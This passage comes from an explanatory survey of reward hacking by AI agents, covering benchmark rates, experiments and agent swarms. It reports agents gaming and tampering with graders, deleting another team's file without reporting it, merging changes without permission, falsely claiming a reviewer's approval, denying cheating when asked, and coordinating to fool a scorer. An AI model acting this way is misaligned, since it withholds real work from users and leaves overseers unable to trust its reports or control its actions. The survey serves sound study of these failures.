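| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

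The "no warning" column includes both gaming and behaviour that many users would accept. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid opening them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without it. The log also records only whether an agent opened a file, not whether it used the contents, so an agent that opened a test file during a general search would count too.

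This doubt doesn't apply to the two columns on the right, where most of the models nearly always obeyed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. It also opened the files more often after a general warning than with no warning, but each condition had fewer than 90 runs, so the difference could be due to chance. GLM-5.2 found a loophole in one ban. It had already run the scripts in the folder, and reasoned that the instruction prohibited only reading them.

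Developers rarely know a loophole well enough to name it, so Roth and colleagues regard the general warning as the most realistic condition. With that warning, even the more obedient models opened the files in 12–25% of runs. These rates are a lower bound on gaming, because the log records only the shortcuts that the researchers planted.

Under that general warning, agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, in line with Gui's results. But Gui's agents usually searched for an answer after getting stuck, whereas half of the agents that opened Roth and colleagues' planted files did so within the first quarter of the run. This is probably because an agent sees the planted file as soon as it lists the files in its working folder, while Gui had removed the answers, so agents had to search for them.

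### Rates for the models of late 2026

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

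| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, and Google's newer models did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour a great deal, at least on tests of this kind.

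Some of the scenarios don't involve writing code. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A developer interested only in test gaming can't get its rate from the overall figure.

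The average also doesn't show how cheating is spread across the 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4.0%, as would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1% is compatible with either pattern. If its cheating is concentrated, a user whose work resembles the worst scenario would encounter much more of it than the average. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also stops outsiders from checking which behaviours the test counts as cheating.

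Other tests of recent models give higher figures. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity exercises with a fixed set of rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five sometimes broke the rules or bypassed the intended solution, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on chains of tool-using steps, where an agent could skip a verification step or work out the answer from stray information, and found that the lowest rate of such shortcuts was 0%.

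GPT-5.6 Sol took part in enough of these tests to show how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | Share of runs or tasks with gaming |
|---|---|
| Planted folder, with an explicit ban | 0% |
| *EvilGenie* | 2% or less |
| UK cybersecurity exercises | 12.6% |
| Planted folder, with a general warning | 15.9% |
| Planted folder, with no warning | 34.5% |
| *ImpossibleBench* | 78% or more |

The models' ranking also changes from one benchmark to another. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on *EvilGenie* and *ImpossibleBench* as well, and GLM-5.2, which opened the planted files most often of the four, gamed the impossible tests least. A model trained not to take one kind of shortcut may still take another, so a low rate of gaming on one benchmark is weak evidence of a low rate on others.

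Difficulty also complicates comparisons over time. Gabor and colleagues found that Anthropic's newer reasoning models gamed the study's problems less than older ones did. They point out that the problems stayed the same while the models improved, so gaming may have moved to harder tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a round-up by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a case consistent with this. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. That figure includes cheating that failed, and a round-up of reward hacking tends to collect the most striking cases.

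Rates are lower in everyday use than in most of these tests, presumably because most everyday tasks contain no obvious shortcut. Zhang also looked for agents evading oversight in the 8,600 real coding sessions described earlier, and found severe cases in around 2% of sessions. Some agents merged changes without permission or claimed that a reviewing agent had approved them when it had not. Others reasoned that they should not disable a test and then disabled it. The 2% figure comes from an AI judge, so the doubts about judges apply to it too.

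### Does the model pursue the task or the grader?

The benchmark rates are all reliable guides to a model's behaviour at work only if it behaves the same way in tests. A tentative experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026 casts doubt on whether it does. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when told that it was being tested. If the model can recognise a benchmark without being told, its measured cheating rate may be too low. The result comes from a single environment, so it is not enough to correct figures such as Gray Swan's 4.1%.

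Such a drop has at least two possible explanations. The model may be seeking the approval of whoever grades it, which researchers call reward-seeking, and may expect a tester to be watching for cheats. Or it may be trying to do the task as it understands it, and may read the mention of a test as a request to follow the rules strictly. Reward-seeking is more worrying, because a reward-seeking model will work honestly only where it expects the grader to notice cheating.

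In most training tasks, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what the user asks, because the grader rewards what the task asks for. To tell them apart, a researcher has to keep the task fixed and change only what the model believes about the grader. Suppose a user asks for the shortest possible program, and the model is told in some runs that the grader prefers long programs and in others that it prefers short ones. If 50% of the programs are long when the model is told the grader prefers long ones, and 10% are long when it is told the opposite, the model's belief about the grader changed the result in at least 40% of cases. A model that followed only the user's request would write long programs equally often in both conditions. The instructions must make clear what the user wants, or the model could reasonably treat the grader's preference as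 a clue to it.

In 59.3% of the runs that both *BaitBench* judges classed as gaming, the agent had, in writing, identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. This is some indirect evidence that many of these agents did not take the shortcut unknowingly.

Prasad and colleagues also compared matched runs in which an agent gamed the task both with and without the rule against it. With the rule, the share of agents that openly called the method invalid rose from 9.7% to 26.5%, and the share that presented it as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%. The rule required agents to report such problems and discard the affected result, but some reported the problem and submitted the result anyway.

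This looks like a model pursuing a high score, but the instructions could also explain it. They also told the agent to get the lowest possible error, so submitting its best-scoring program with a warning attached may be an attempt to meet both demands. Requiring more reflection did not reduce gaming. When agents had to label every experiment as valid or invalid, 56.3% of the runs with at least one logged experiment still gamed the task, compared with 55.6% of the matching runs without that requirement.

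Users also can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the models in the UK exercises would not admit to cheating when questioned. Models do sometimes report a shortcut, as Claude Opus 5 did unprompted with the planted folder, but in that case it had broken no explicit rule.

### From gaming tests to sabotage

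A model that learns to game tests may learn more than coding tricks. Anthropic investigated this in a study published in November 2025. The researchers further trained a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning, using documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments where these cheats worked, taken from those Anthropic used for its own models.

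Once the model began to cheat successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its misbehaviour rose on all six of the study's other evaluations, though the training had rewarded only passing tests. It deceived people about its aims and cooperated with users who had harmful plans. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their study, in 12% of cases it tried to weaken a tool for detecting cheating. Misbehaviour did not rise in the comparison run, which used the same environments but discouraged cheating. This suggests that the cheating caused the rise, rather than training on code in general.

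Changing one instruction in the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable in these tasks reduced the model's wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although it still cheated almost every time. A likely explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking one rule may generalise to breaking others, and permitted cheating breaks no rule. Ordinary safety training on conversations was less effective, because the model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

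The permissive prompt does not stop the model from learning to cheat. Wong and colleagues got mixed results with a similar prompt, but they measured whether the cheating persisted, not whether it led to wider misbehaviour, so their results don't conflict with Anthropic's. A developer could contain the sabotage and still have a model that games its tests.

Anthropic's researchers also made cheating unusually likely by supplying the knowledge of how to cheat and choosing environments they knew to be vulnerable. The experiment therefore shows what can follow when a model learns to cheat often and against the evident rules, but it does not estimate how often this happens in commercial training. Anthropic studied these consequences again in August 2026, with a newer model, in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. According to InternetUA's summary, this time too, models that learned to cheat in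 training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

Fine-tuning on examples can have a similar effect without reinforcement learning. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on invented scenarios in which gaming the measure did little damage. This raised its rate of successful gaming from 28% to 78% on scenarios in which gaming would cause serious harm. All the scenarios had a similar structure, so the model may have largely learned to look for the loophole in a familiar kind of puzzle.

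Another result is harder to explain this way. When the training scenarios contained no oversight, the model still became more willing to game tasks that required evading oversight, and its success rate on them rose from 23% to 50%. The untrained model already gamed about a quarter of both kinds of scenario. The effect was smaller in GPT-4.1-mini, which gives no reason to expect larger models to be less prone to it.

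These studies and Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzle suggest that gaming could pass from one generation of models to the next. In the puzzle, some models learned to cheat even when only about 1% of the worked examples were cheats. A developer who fine-tunes a new model on an older one's test-passing solutions may therefore pass on the older model's cheats too.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

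Agents can also learn to cheat from one another while they work, with no change to their weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The rate was 4% for agents that had seen only legitimate work, according to Newsroom America.

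Vaid found that rejecting a teammate's cheat did little to stop the agent from cheating too. That is hard to reconcile with the innocent explanation, which is that the agent sees a cheat accepted and concludes that the rules allow it, as a new employee might after watching a colleague's shortcut pass review. Seeing the cheat may matter mainly because the agent learns that a shortcut exists and how to use it. The habit also carried over to new tasks, where the agent had not seen a cheat accepted or rejected.

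In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If the whole difference is due to the neighbour, each cheat an agent sees raises its own chance of cheating by 42 percentage points. A cheat visible to two other agents would then lead to 0.84 further cheats on average, and the behaviour would tend to die out. If three agents could see it, the average would be 1.26, and cheating would spread until most of the exposed agents cheated. A developer could therefore slow the spread by limiting which agents see one another's work, but this would lose some of the benefit of teamwork.

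These experiments deliberately exposed agents to a cheat, so they measure how readily a cheat spreads once it appears, not how often working teams would produce one. Something similar has also happened without researchers setting it up. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation but found a way to exchange messages, which they used to look for a general method of fooling their benchmark's scorer.

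*EvilGenie* and the planted-folder test both run one agent at a time, so they would miss this effect. A model that cheats in 2% of its runs alone could easily pass either test and still cheat in nearly half of its runs beside an agent that has already found the shortcut.
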